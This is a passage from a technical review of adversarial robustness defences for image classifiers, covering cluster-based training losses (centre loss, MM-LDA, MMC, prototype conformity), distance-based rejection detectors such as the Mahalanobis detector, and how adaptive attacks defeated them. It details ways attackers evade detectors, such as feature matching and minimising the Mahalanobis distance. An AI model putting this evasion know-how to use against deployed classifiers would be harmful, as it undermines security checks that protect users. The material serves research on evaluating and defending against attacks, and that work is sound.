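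A small drop in the defence's robust accuracy would change the conclusion. If it fell below about 36%, then at every value of a either the undefended network or adversarial training would be better. If it fell to 4.9%, the defence would lose nine points of clean accuracy with no gain in robust accuracy.

The early-layer defence's five-point advantage on clean images may come from a weak adversarially trained baseline. Sun and colleagues do not describe how they carried out adversarial training. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Pang and colleagues had 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.8% robust accuracy at the same budget, both higher than the early-layer defence achieved. The architectures and attacks differ, so this is not a direct comparison.

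## Does training the network to form tight, well-separated clusters make the defence work?

On the evidence so far, training the network to form tight, well-separated clusters does not make the defence work. Researchers have designed several training losses that pull the features of each class together, push the classes apart, or both. Some of the resulting networks appeared to keep more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. But when other researchers attacked two of the best-known versions more carefully, with perturbations of up to about 8/255, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

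The approach is attractive because training needs no adversarial examples and little extra computation. Clean accuracy usually stays within one or two percentage points of an ordinary network's.

### Centre loss

The simplest of these losses adds one term to cross-entropy. Wen and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for face recognition, and Agarwal, Nguyen and Schonfeld (2018) proposed it as a defence in *Improving Robustness to Adversarial Examples by Encouraging Discriminative Features*. For a feature vector z from class y, the loss is

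cross-entropy + (λ/2) ‖z − c_y‖²

where c_y is the centre of class y and λ sets the strength of the new term. Agarwal and colleagues used λ = 1. Cross-entropy separates the classes, and the new term pulls z towards its own centre with a force proportional to the distance. The new term doesn't push anything apart. Without cross-entropy, the network could reduce it to zero by mapping every image and every centre to the same point.

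In *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues update the class centres as the features change during training. If a batch contains n images of a class, that class's centre moves a fraction αn/(n + 1) of the way towards the average of their features, where α is a rate chosen in advance. With α = 0.5 and three images, it moves 37.5% of the way.

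Agarwal and colleagues trained five networks of each kind. On CIFAR-10, centre loss raised the average accuracy of ResNet-18 under PGD from 0.81% to 29.26% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.97% to 94.52%. Two other groups found much smaller gains at 8/255. Pang and colleagues measured 4.3% with centre loss and 3.6% without it, using 50 steps of PGD on ResNet-32. Mustafa and colleagues applied centre loss at several layers of ResNet-110 and measured 6.93%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network.

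The networks of Agarwal and colleagues still chose labels with a linear head, so PGD at least attacked the rule that the networks used. A smaller budget might explain part of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues do not state the budget for their CIFAR-10 attacks, but a single gradient step left their ordinary ResNet-18 with 68.64% accuracy, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary network of Mustafa and colleagues after a single step at 0.03.

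Some of their attacks may also have failed to find adversarial examples that existed. Besides PGD, they used the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It normally sets no limit on the size of that change, so it should eventually fool almost any network. It reduced DenseNet-40's accuracy to 0.18%, compared with 23.91% under PGD, but left ResNet-18 at 59.57%, about twice its accuracy under PGD. The ResNet-18 result is more likely to reflect a failed search than real robustness. Under a black-box attack that changed a single pixel, ResNet-18 was about equally accurate with centre loss (84.68%) and without it (84.16%).

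Pang and colleagues also ran C&W. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest changes it found averaged 0.07 in length for both the ordinary network and the one with centre loss. In that comparison, centre loss had not moved the decision boundaries noticeably further from the images.

### Preset centres as far apart as possible

Centre loss leaves the spacing of the classes to cross-entropy. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018) instead fixes the spacing before training. The method, MM-LDA, assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution with a spread of 1 in every direction. Under this assumption, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of spread, equals the Euclidean distance.

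Under this assumption, the average distance from a feature vector to the boundary with another class is close to half the distance between the two centres, provided the centres are far apart. An attacker can choose the easiest pair of classes, so the best arrangement keeps the two closest centres as far apart as possible.

A short calculation shows how far apart they can be. Take K centres whose average is the origin, none of them longer than R. The squared distances between all pairs add up to K times the sum of the squared lengths, which is at most K²R². There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the average squared distance is at most 2KR²/(K − 1). The closest pair cannot be further apart than the average, which gives

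half the smallest distance ≤ R √(K / (2(K − 1)))

For ten classes and R = 10, the limit is 7.45. The centres reach it only if they all have length R and are equally far from each other. Three such centres form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The general shape, for any number of centres, is called a simplex.

Pang, Du and Zhu build the centres one at a time:

1. Place the first centre at distance 1 along the first axis.
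2. For each later centre, choose its first coordinates so that its inner product with every earlier centre is −1/(K − 1).
3. Set its next coordinate so that its length is 1.
4. When all the centres are in place, multiply them by R.

For three classes, this gives (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) before the last step. The method needs at least K − 1 features.

The network then trains with cross-entropy, using −‖z − μ_i‖²/2 as the score of class i. Because the centres have equal lengths, this is the same as training only the extractor, with an ordinary linear head whose weights are frozen at the centres.

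The first results looked excellent. Pang, Du and Zhu attacked ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with BIM, which is PGD without the random start, and with ILCM, a version that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability. Clean accuracy was 92.0% with MM-LDA and 92.9% without it. The table gives accuracy under attack, with the perturbation budgets converted to pixel levels out of 255.

| Budget | Ordinary network, BIM | MM-LDA, BIM | MM-LDA, ILCM |
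|---|---|---|---|
| 10 levels | 5.5% | 91.2% | 70.0% |
| 31 levels | 4.1% | 90.1% | 42.5% |
| 51 levels | 4.2% | 89.7% | 31.2% |

These figures suggest that BIM overstates the defence's robustness. BIM should be at least as effective as ILCM, because any wrong label counts as a success, including the one ILCM aims for. But at 51 levels, BIM left 89.7% accuracy, while ILCM showed that no more than 31.2% of the images could be robust. Increasing the budget fivefold also made almost no difference to BIM's results.

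Saturated probabilities, described earlier, could explain this. With R = 10, a feature vector at its own class centre scores 111 higher for that class than for any other, which is enough to make BIM's gradient vanish. ILCM is designed to raise the probability of a particular wrong class. The gradient of its loss stays large when that probability is close to zero, so the attack can still move the features.

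Pang, Du and Zhu also found that C&W fooled both networks on nearly every image. It had to change pixel values more for MM-LDA, by about 2.8 levels on average compared with 0.67 for the ordinary network, but the adversarial examples were still close to the original images.

MM-LDA's three developers took part in the later study by Pang and colleagues, which tested the method again. With a budget of 8/255, smaller than any in the table, its accuracy was 9.7% under 50 steps of untargeted PGD and at most 1% under targeted PGD.

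### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

Pang and colleagues argued that MM-LDA had failed to produce tight clusters because it still used cross-entropy. They replaced it with the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss:

½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

The centres μ_i are the same simplex as before, with length 10. The loss only pulls each input's features towards the correct centre. It needs no term to push classes apart, because the centres never move.

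To see how the two losses differ, suppose there are two classes, with the correct one centred at (2, 0) and the other at (−2, 0).

| Feature vector | Cross-entropy, as in MM-LDA | MMC loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.018 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0), the correct centre | 0.0003 | 0 |
| (2, 5) | 0.0003 | 12.5 |
| (10, 0) | almost 0 | 32 |

Cross-entropy is lowest at (10, 0), far beyond the centre, and is the same at (2, 0) and (2, 5). It is low when a feature vector is much closer to its own centre than to the other, even if it is far from both. MMC penalises any distance from the centre, in any direction.

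Minimising MMC is equivalent to fitting a normal distribution with a spread of 1 around each corner of the simplex. Pang and colleagues suggested two looser versions for harder datasets but left both for future work. One lets each centre drift a little from its corner, and the other places similar classes near each other.

Schmidt and colleagues had found that robust classifiers may need far more training images than ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues proposed instead to pack the features of the existing images into tight clusters, so that each feature vector would have many neighbours from its own class. They calculated that, with cross-entropy, an image's relevant neighbours are only those that share both its true class and its closest rival class. On ImageNet, that is between one and two images per pair of classes on average. With MMC, all of the roughly 1,300 images in a class count.

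This argument is weak because it relies on density among features. Packing the features more closely does not give the network any new images, and an attacker looks for images outside the training set. The density of the training features does not show how the extractor treats those images.

### What Pang and colleagues measured

They compared MMC with the earlier losses on ResNet-32 and CIFAR-10, using 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. The comparison included L-GM, a loss by Wan and colleagues that learns a mean and a spread for each class and requires the correct class to win by a set margin. One version of MMC had its centres placed at random on a sphere instead of on a simplex.

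| Training loss | Clean | Targeted PGD | Untargeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | at most 1% | 3.6% |
| Centre loss | 92.8% | at most 1% | 4.3% |
| MM-LDA | 92.4% | at most 1% | 9.7% |
| L-GM | 92.5% | 8.9% | 4.9% |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| MMC, simplex centres | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |

Most of the apparent gain came from the MMC loss, and the simplex added about six points. A deeper network, ResNet-110, reached 34.4% under the targeted attack and 31.4% under the untargeted one.

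As precautions, Pang and colleagues restarted the attack from different random points and checked that 100 or 200 steps gave about the same result as 50. They also replaced cross-entropy in the attack with their own loss, as described earlier.

Some of their other results suggested that the attacks were still too weak. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 kept 21.9% accuracy under the untargeted attack but only 15.1% under the targeted one. On CIFAR-10, when they doubled the budget to 16/255, the figures were 17.5% and 13.4%. Any successful targeted adversarial example also counts as a success for an untargeted attacker, so the untargeted attack had missed some adversarial examples.

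The average successful C&W change had a length of 0.17, about a tenth of the maximum of 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows. The two measures are not directly comparable, because C&W may concentrate its changes on a few pixels and exceed 8/255 there. Even so, such short changes are also hard to reconcile with a quarter of the images being robust at 8/255.

### Two accounts of the same defence

Tramèr and colleagues chose MMC for their re-tests to represent defences that replace the training loss. They expected it to be a strong candidate because it improved on MM-LDA. They describe the original tests less favourably than the account above, writing that the MMC paper "does not perform an analysis of robustness to adaptive attacks" and that its version of PGD maximised cross-entropy.

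The published paper contradicts this, since it has a section on adaptive attacks and an appendix that lists the attacks' loss functions. Tramèr and colleagues may have worked from an earlier version, but they do not mention one. They start from an accuracy of 24% on CIFAR-10, close to the 24.8% that Pang and colleagues report for the untargeted adaptive attack.

Both groups agree on how the network chooses a label, so the disagreement does not affect the new attack. The gap of about 200 between the class scores reminded Tramèr and colleagues of an older defence called distillation, which also produces extreme scores and fails once the attacker divides them by a large constant. Dividing the scores lowered the MMC network's accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%, which they took as a sign that the attack needed a better loss.

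Their final attack, described earlier, minimises ‖z − μ_i‖² for each wrong class i in turn. At a budget of about 8/255, it reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

The loss is the one Pang and colleagues had used in their targeted attack, apart from a factor of ½ that does not affect PGD. The main difference seems to be the number of targets. Pang and colleagues describe the attack for one target label per image and do not describe repeating it for the other eight. One target left 26.6% of the images correctly classified. If the attempts at different targets were independent, nine would leave less than 0.001% (0.266⁹). They are not independent, because some images are harder to attack than others, but the calculation shows that trying every target could account for nearly the whole gap.

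The untargeted attack had a different fault, the inconsistent loss discussed earlier. Pang and colleagues had a better loss available, the difference between the squared distances to the correct centre and to the closest wrong one. They used it only in the C&W attack, and for that attack they reported the average size of the change rather than the accuracy at a fixed budget.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences before publishing. The developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked. Those of the thirteenth, whom the paper does not identify, did not reply.

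### Prototype conformity loss

Mustafa and colleagues took a third approach, in which the reference points are free to move and the loss itself pushes them apart. They introduced it in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Each class has one learned prototype, p_i. For a feature vector z from class y, the loss is

‖z − p_y‖ − average over wrong classes j of (‖z − p_j‖ + ‖p_y − p_j‖)

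The first distance pulls z towards its own prototype, the second pushes it away from the other prototypes, and the third pushes the prototypes apart. Training adds this loss to cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the network first trains with cross-entropy alone for 200 epochs, then with both losses for another 300.

Mustafa and colleagues apply the loss at several depths of the network, through small side branches that turn the intermediate features into shorter vectors. The aim is to separate the classes before the last layer, so that an attack has less opportunity to build up. They found that the loss had the most effect in the deeper layers. They also found that choosing the label by the closest prototype was as accurate as using an ordinary linear head, which they used for the reported results.

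In the later paper, the formula has the square of every distance. This looks like a minor change, but it removes the pull towards the prototype. When the squares are expanded, the ‖z‖² from the first term cancels the average of those from the second. What remains is

−2 z · (p_y − average of the wrong prototypes) + terms that do not contain z

The loss therefore keeps falling as z moves away from the wrong prototypes, even after z has passed its own. In the two-class example above, the part of the loss that depends on z falls from −16 at the correct prototype to −80 at (10, 0). In the version without squares, the triangle inequality ensures that no position of z gives a lower value than the correct prototype. Both papers print the same accuracy figures for the attacks, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

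Neither version limits the distance between prototypes. A network can lower the loss by doubling all its features and prototypes, which doubles every distance. The predicted labels stay the same, and an attacker needs the same pixel change as before, because that change now moves the features twice as far.

The same problem affects the theoretical argument for the method. Mustafa and colleagues consider the region of feature space that an attacker can reach from each image. If λ is the greatest distance from the centre of such a region to its edge, a gap of more than 2λ between the closest images of different classes guarantees robustness. That is correct, but the loss only widens the gap and includes nothing to keep λ small.

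### Claims for prototype conformity loss

Mustafa and colleagues report that a network without adversarial training had 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03, compared with 0.01% for an ordinary network. They also compared several distance-based losses, applying each one at several layers of the same architecture. Contrastive loss pulls pairs of images together if they belong to the same class and pushes them apart if they don't. Triplet loss requires an image to be closer to another image of its own class than to one of a different class.

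| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.80% | 0.0% | 72.6% | 0.2% |
| Centre | 86.29% | 6.93% | 67.8% | 6.1% |
| Contrastive | 86.9% | 24.5% | 67.1% | 9.0% |
| Triplet | 89.75% | 25.51% | 68.1% | 9.1% |
| Prototype conformity | 90.45% | 27.2% | 71.9% | 25.9% |

The later paper adds an attack it calls adaptive, which maximises cross-entropy and the prototype loss together. Accuracy fell only from 27.2% to 27.09%. Mustafa and colleagues took this as evidence of robustness, but the new attack may not have been any stronger than the old one. With the squared formula, maximising the prototype loss pushes z from its own prototype towards the average of all the wrong ones. As with cross-entropy on the preset centres, this direction may not lead efficiently to any particular wrong class. The attack also ran for only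 ten steps, which is a short search.

### What AutoAttack found

Croce and Hein included both MMC and prototype conformity loss in their large test of published defences. The MMC network had no adversarial training.

It is less certain whether the other network had adversarial training. Croce and Hein list only one network for prototype conformity loss, and their results do not show whether it did. Its published accuracy, which they give as 32.32%, is closer to the figures Mustafa and colleagues report without adversarial training (27.2% under PGD and 32.6% under BIM) than to those reported with it (42.5% to 46.7% under PGD).

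| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MMC | Prototype conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.52% | 89.16% |
| Published robust accuracy | 31.4% | 32.32% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.48% | 8.16% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 0.00% | 1.13% |
| Boundary-seeking attack | 0.00% | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 35.82% | 33.91% |
| All four combined | 0.00% | 0.28% |

Both defences failed, but the original tests had probably overestimated them for different reasons. Against prototype conformity loss, an attack on ordinary cross-entropy was enough to cut accuracy to 8.16%. This attack used 100 steps, so the earlier figure may have been too high mostly because the original search was too short. Square Attack was much less effective than the gradient attacks, so there is little sign of gradient masking.

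The MMC network shows the opposite pattern. Attacks using the cross-entropy loss barely reduced its accuracy, even with 100 steps, and Square Attack did far better. With the DLR loss instead, an untargeted attack with five restarts reduced accuracy to 0.49%, so an attacker does not need to target each class separately. The attacker also does not need a method designed for this defence, because the DLR loss uses only the class scores.

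Croce and Hein also tested an MMC network with adversarial training, which had 43.48% accuracy under attack. The effect of the clusters alone can be measured only in the network trained without adversarial examples, and its accuracy under attack was 0%.

Neither re-evaluation includes the centre-loss networks of Agarwal and colleagues, L-GM, MM-LDA, or the contrastive and triplet versions of Mustafa and colleagues. The figures of 24.5% and 25.51% for the contrastive and triplet versions come from the same ten-step attack that gave prototype conformity loss 27.2%, so they deserve little confidence until someone runs a stronger attack. More recent evidence is also discouraging, since Alqithami's 2026 networks, described earlier, which penalise spread-out classes, had near-zero accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

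### Why better clusters were not enough

The MMC network's failure is particularly informative because its centres are as far apart as their length allows. If the training had worked as intended, an attacker would have had to move the features a long way.

The attacker could do so because the extractor amplifies small changes. The average successful C&W change had a length of 0.17 in pixel space. To move features from their centre to the boundary, the extractor has to stretch this to at least 7.45, about 44 times its length. Many test images start less than 7.45 from the boundary, so the typical amplification may be lower.

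Centre loss, MMC and prototype conformity loss depend only on the features of the training images. The features can therefore change sharply just beside those images without affecting the loss, as in Alqithami's networks with narrow spikes.

The training had some effect on the features' sensitivity. The average C&W change was 0.17 for MMC, more than twice the 0.07 for an ordinary network but well below the 0.63 to 0.68 for networks with adversarial training. When Pang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the test images, MMC kept 69.3% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for cross-entropy. Random noise does not depend on a gradient or an attack loss, so gradient masking cannot explain that gain.

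MMC may therefore offer some protection against changes much smaller than 8/255. The C&W averages are weaker evidence for this than the noise test, because C&W can also miss the smallest change. Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor Croce and Hein report results for MMC at a smaller budget, where a modest gain might still be visible.

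## Does refusing inputs far from every centroid stop the attack?

Refusing inputs far from every centroid stops many attacks that ignore the check, but it has done little against attackers who take it into account. These attackers can change an image so that its features move into the middle of a wrong cluster and look like those of an ordinary image. The evidence for this comes mainly from networks without adversarial training.

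With rejection, the classifier still finds the closest centroid, but accepts its label only if z lies within a set distance τ of it. Otherwise it gives no label, and the system might ask for another picture or pass the image to a person. Bendale and Boult introduced a related method, OpenMax, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), so that a network could label inputs from classes absent from its training data as "unknown". They found that it also rejected many adversarial images.

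### Choosing the threshold

The operator usually chooses τ using only clean images, by measuring how far correctly labelled images lie from their centroids and picking a τ that accepts a chosen share of them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) accept 99% in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, although they set their threshold on the network's confidence instead of a distance.

The images used to set the threshold should not be the ones that supplied the centroids, because training images usually lie closer to their centroids than new images do. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested a detector that estimates a separate spread for each class. When the threshold was set on the same images used for those estimates, the detector seemed to resist an attack, but it was rejecting 77% of new clean images.

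Sun and colleagues instead chose the threshold that best separated clean images from adversarial ones, so the threshold depends on the attack used to make the adversarial images.

A lower distance threshold τ catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. Suppose that each image has two features, each varying around the class centroid with a standard deviation of 1, and that two centroids are 8 apart. The share of clean images further than τ from their centroid is then e^(−τ²/2). Suppose also that an attack designed without the check in mind stops soon after crossing the boundary, at a distance from the wrong centroid that averages 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

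| Clean images rejected | Threshold τ | Attacks missed | Shortest move from own centroid to an accepted wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.15 | 0.3% | 5.85 |
| 5% | 2.45 | 1.8% | 5.55 |
| 1% | 3.03 | 18% | 4.97 |
| 0.1% | 3.72 | 67% | 4.28 |

When attacks are rare, even a 5% false rejection rate can mean that most rejections are mistakes. If 100 images in 100,000 are adversarial, the classifier rejects 98 of them along with 4,995 clean ones, so about 98% of its rejections are mistakes. The classifier would have mislabelled some of those clean images anyway, so Stutz and colleagues count a rejection as a loss only if the image would have been classified correctly.

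### What changes for the attacker

Without rejection, an attacker in this example has to move z by 4 to get from its own centroid to the boundary. With a threshold of 2.45, the attacker has to move z by 5.55, which is 39% further. In general, if two centroids are D apart and the threshold τ is less than D/2, rejection raises the distance from D/2 to D − τ. For a feature vector that starts on its own centroid, rejection therefore always less than doubles the distance, however strict the threshold.

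Rejection also changes the best attack loss. Minimising the distance from z to a wrong centroid was inefficient against the plain rule, but it suits the attacker once rejection is added, because every component of that distance then affects whether the input is refused.

Refusing distant inputs makes the task easier for an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system. Moving z by 2.45 in any direction away from its centroid is enough to get a genuine image refused, unless the move ends inside another cluster. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) warns that attackers can exploit detectors in this way.

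Gragnaniello and colleagues' attacks, described earlier, had to bring the features within 0.2 of the target centroid. That condition is similar to this one, and the attacks usually met it.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested rejection more directly, using GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, with either its ordinary softmax output or OpenMax. OpenMax compares an image's 1,000 class scores with the average scores for each class, and uses the distances to estimate the probability that the image belongs to no known class. It rejects the image if that probability is higher than the probability of each known class.

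The researchers took eight photographs and tried to turn each into all 999 wrong classes, with up to 500 gradient steps per attempt. One version of the attack aimed for an extreme set of scores, 100 for the target class and −100 for every other. The other aimed for the target's average scores. Averaged over the eight photographs, the success rates were:

| Attack aims for | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
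| Extreme scores | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| Average scores of the target class | 99.4% | 99.5% |

OpenMax stopped almost a fifth of the first attacks, probably because they produced more extreme scores than real images do. It gave no protection once the attack aimed for the class average. The changes to the images were hard to see, with average similarity to the original photograph between 0.991 and 0.997, where 1 means identical. Rozsa and colleagues set no fixed perturbation budget, so their test does not measure robust accuracy at 8/255 or any other limit.

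They also started from two images of random noise, which OpenMax correctly rejected. By making small changes to either image, they could get OpenMax to accept it as any of about 95% of the 1,000 classes. An image can therefore lie close to a class centroid without looking anything like the class.

### The Mahalanobis detector

A single distance threshold treats all features alike, even though some vary much more than others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, correct for this with the Mahalanobis distance. The squared distance from z to the centroid of class c is

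(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix shared by all classes. It records how much each feature varies around its class centroid and how the features vary together. If two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 4, a shift of 1 from the centroid in the first feature adds 25 to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds about 0.06.

The detector leaves the original classifier in place and decides whether to trust the input:

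1. At several layers, find the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance.
2. Change the image very slightly in the direction that reduces this distance, then measure it again. Lee and colleagues found that this separates normal inputs from abnormal ones more clearly.
3. Combine the distances from all the layers into one score, using weights learned from examples of clean, noisy and adversarial images.
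4. Reject the image if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold.

Lee and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random clean image as more normal than a random adversarial one. Guessing gives 50%. For a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, they trained the detector either on examples of the attack it would face or only on FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step.

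| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained only on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 91.6% | 78.1% |
| C&W | 95.8% | 93.9% |

Lee and colleagues describe 95.8% in their introduction as the share of C&W examples caught while accepting 95% of clean images. Their results table lists the same figure as an AUROC, which is probably correct. If the scores of clean and adversarial images follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 95.8% means catching about 79% of attacks while rejecting 5% of clean images, and an AUROC of 78.1% means catching about 29%.

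An operator can also use the same distance to choose the label. On CIFAR-10, this was as accurate as the ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 73.5% for a 101-layer ResNet and from 68.7% to 63.3% for an 18-layer one. Using the distance only for detection avoids that loss.

The class centroids contribute little to detecting adversarial examples. Kamoi and Kobayashi, in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), replaced them with a single normal distribution fitted to all classes together. On a DenseNet for CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 84.9% to 82.3% for C&W and from 83.4% to 81.1% for DeepFool. Leaving out the nine directions in which features varied most also made little difference. Ten class means can differ along at most nine directions, so those nine are probably the ones that separate the classes. The detector seems to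 work mainly by picking up unusual values in features that have little to do with the label.

### Why high detection rates did not last

Standard attacks leave traces that a detector can learn. Tramèr and colleagues point out that C&W stops abnormally close to the decision boundary, while PGD produces abnormally high confidence. An attacker can avoid both by aiming for the confidence of an ordinary image. *ML-LOO* (2019) varied the confidence of C&W examples at random, without using the detector's gradients, and the Mahalanobis detector failed to detect them effectively even after training on such examples.

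Lee and colleagues tested an attack on the detector itself by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a target class. The attack produced images that looked like random noise, and the detector could still tell them from real CIFAR-10 images. The test provides little evidence about adversarial examples, which start from a real image and stay close to it.

Borji's 2026 experiments show that an attacker can easily reduce the distance. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a Mahalanobis detector with a threshold that rejected 5% of new clean images flagged 98% of ordinary PGD examples. It also flagged every image from a different kind of attack, which changes an image until people cannot recognise it while the network still assigns the original label. When that attack also minimised the Mahalanobis distance, the detector flagged none of the images, and the attack still succeeded every time. A second detector,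 fitted to different images, failed in the same way, so the attacker did not need to know the exact centroids or covariance.

These attacks were easier than ordinary adversarial attacks because they only had to keep the features near their original class, and they made much larger changes to the input. The changes had a length of about 12, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74. The experiment shows that the distance the detector measures is easy to manipulate, but not that an attacker can always reach a wrong cluster within a small budget.

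Tramèr and colleagues' feature-matching attacks, described earlier, reach another class with perturbations within 8/255. An input whose features perfectly match those of a clean image passes any threshold that the clean image passes. In principle, a detector that reads several layers doesn't prevent this, because matching the earliest of them makes all the later ones match too. In practice, an early layer may be harder to match.

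One of these attacks cut the noise-based detector's detection rate to 0%, although its developers had claimed 71.4%. The detector therefore rejected clean images more often than adversarial ones. Using ten sources of noise instead of one did not help, since that version caught only 10% of the first, simpler attacks, compared with 17% for the single-source version.

The generative classifier built on the features of a VGG network used a check closer to centroid rejection. It refused an image whose class probabilities were too far from the average for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, an attack that targeted only the classifier evaded this check 90% of the time, and copying the features of a clean image raised the rate to 100%.

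The Mahalanobis detector is still a common baseline, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that, on medical scans, the Mahalanobis detector was less accurate than a new noise-based detector and falsely rejected more inputs. The paper also describes the Mahalanobis detector as still vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and argues that the new detector is safer because attacks that survive random noise are hard to create. Tramèr and colleagues successfully attacked a noise-based detector, which is a good reason to doubt this.

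### Checking several random projections

In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022) replace the distance threshold with a vote. They project an image's 512 features onto eight random 16-dimensional spaces and find the nearest centroid in each. They treat the image as adversarial if too few of the eight votes agree. They reason that an attack relies on a limited set of fragile features, and that some projections will give those features less weight.

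The detector needs only clean images for calibration. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, its AUROC was mostly between 0.92 and 0.98 against untargeted attacks. Its AUROC was lower against attacks that aimed for a particular class, at 0.86 to 0.89 for most and about 0.52 for FGSM. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it was between 0.74 and 0.79 against gradient-based attacks.

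Drenkow and colleagues also tested a Mahalanobis detector without training it on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it scored only 0.50 to 0.60 with a small set of clean images, and 0.83 to 0.90 with ten times as many. Lee and colleagues' higher figures may therefore depend partly on training the detector on adversarial examples.

None of these tests used an attack aimed at the vote, which Drenkow and colleagues left to future work. An attacker does not need the vote to have a gradient, though they count its absence as an advantage. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so features deep inside a wrong cluster should be closest to the same wrong centroid in most projections. An adversarial image whose features exactly matched those of a clean image would get the same votes as that image. The weaker results against targeted attacks are consistent with this concern.

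### Rejection on adversarially trained networks

Tramèr and colleagues expected their attack to be less effective on adversarially trained networks, because matching is harder on them. They left open how well a detector would work on such a network and whether a better attack exists.

Later tests answer this only indirectly. Borji repeated the Mahalanobis attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 45% accuracy under PGD, and again evaded the detector without reducing the attack's success. But this attack kept the original label and made large changes, so it didn't need to move the features to another class within a small budget, which is what adversarial training makes difficult.

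Training the detector on attacks has shown some promise. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) describes a detector that compares an image's features with those of a typical image of the class the network predicts. A white-box attack defeated it at first, but largely failed after the detector was trained on such attacks. The evaluation used the same kind of attack as the training, so a stronger one might still succeed.

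Stutz and colleagues instead train the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on adversarial examples. For an unaltered image, the training target gives the correct class a probability of 1. As the perturbation grows towards the budget ε, the target moves towards equal probabilities for all classes. The weight on the correct label is (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ, where δ is the perturbation and ρ controls how quickly the weight falls. With ρ = 10, the weight is 0.35 at a tenth of the budget and 0.001 at half.

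During training, the attack maximises confidence in a wrong label, which is also what an attacker needs to do to get past the check. Stutz and colleagues tested the trained model with seven such attacks, using up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. They report that it was more robust than Lee and colleagues' detector to kinds of perturbation absent from training. They also found that rejecting low-confidence images helps ordinary adversarial training.

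A centroid defence could use the same principle by training the network to keep the features of adversarial examples away from every wrong centroid. Rejection would then detect examples pushed out of their own cluster, because the attacker could not reach a wrong cluster within the perturbation budget. Adding a threshold to a trained network does not change where the attacker can move the features.

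## Do centroids add anything to adversarial training?

Centroids and learned prototypes appear to add little to adversarial training. In the most reliable comparison, prototypes raised clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point each. A newer method reports robustness gains of up to 5.6 points, but the label it gives an image depends on the other images in the batch, so attacks may fail to find many of its adversarial examples.

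### Adversarial training and the current record

For each batch of images, adversarial training runs a short PGD attack on the current network, often ten steps, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over training images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. A ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient calculations per batch, which account for most of the computation. TRADES instead minimises the loss on the clean image plus β times the largest difference an attacker can create between the predictions for the clean and altered images. A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy.

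In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was a very large WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images. The leading CIFAR-100 network had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Most tests of prototypes use much smaller networks and no extra images, so their results are best compared with those of the same network without prototypes.

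The leaderboard also shows that a small gain can easily disappear. Other researchers added a module called MeanSparse to each of these two networks after training. It seemed to help until someone adapted the attack by running the module as usual but computing gradients through a smooth approximation of it.

| Robust accuracy | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
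|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Gains of about two points turned into small losses. Any centroid method that claims a gain of this size needs an equally careful test.

### Preset centres with adversarial training

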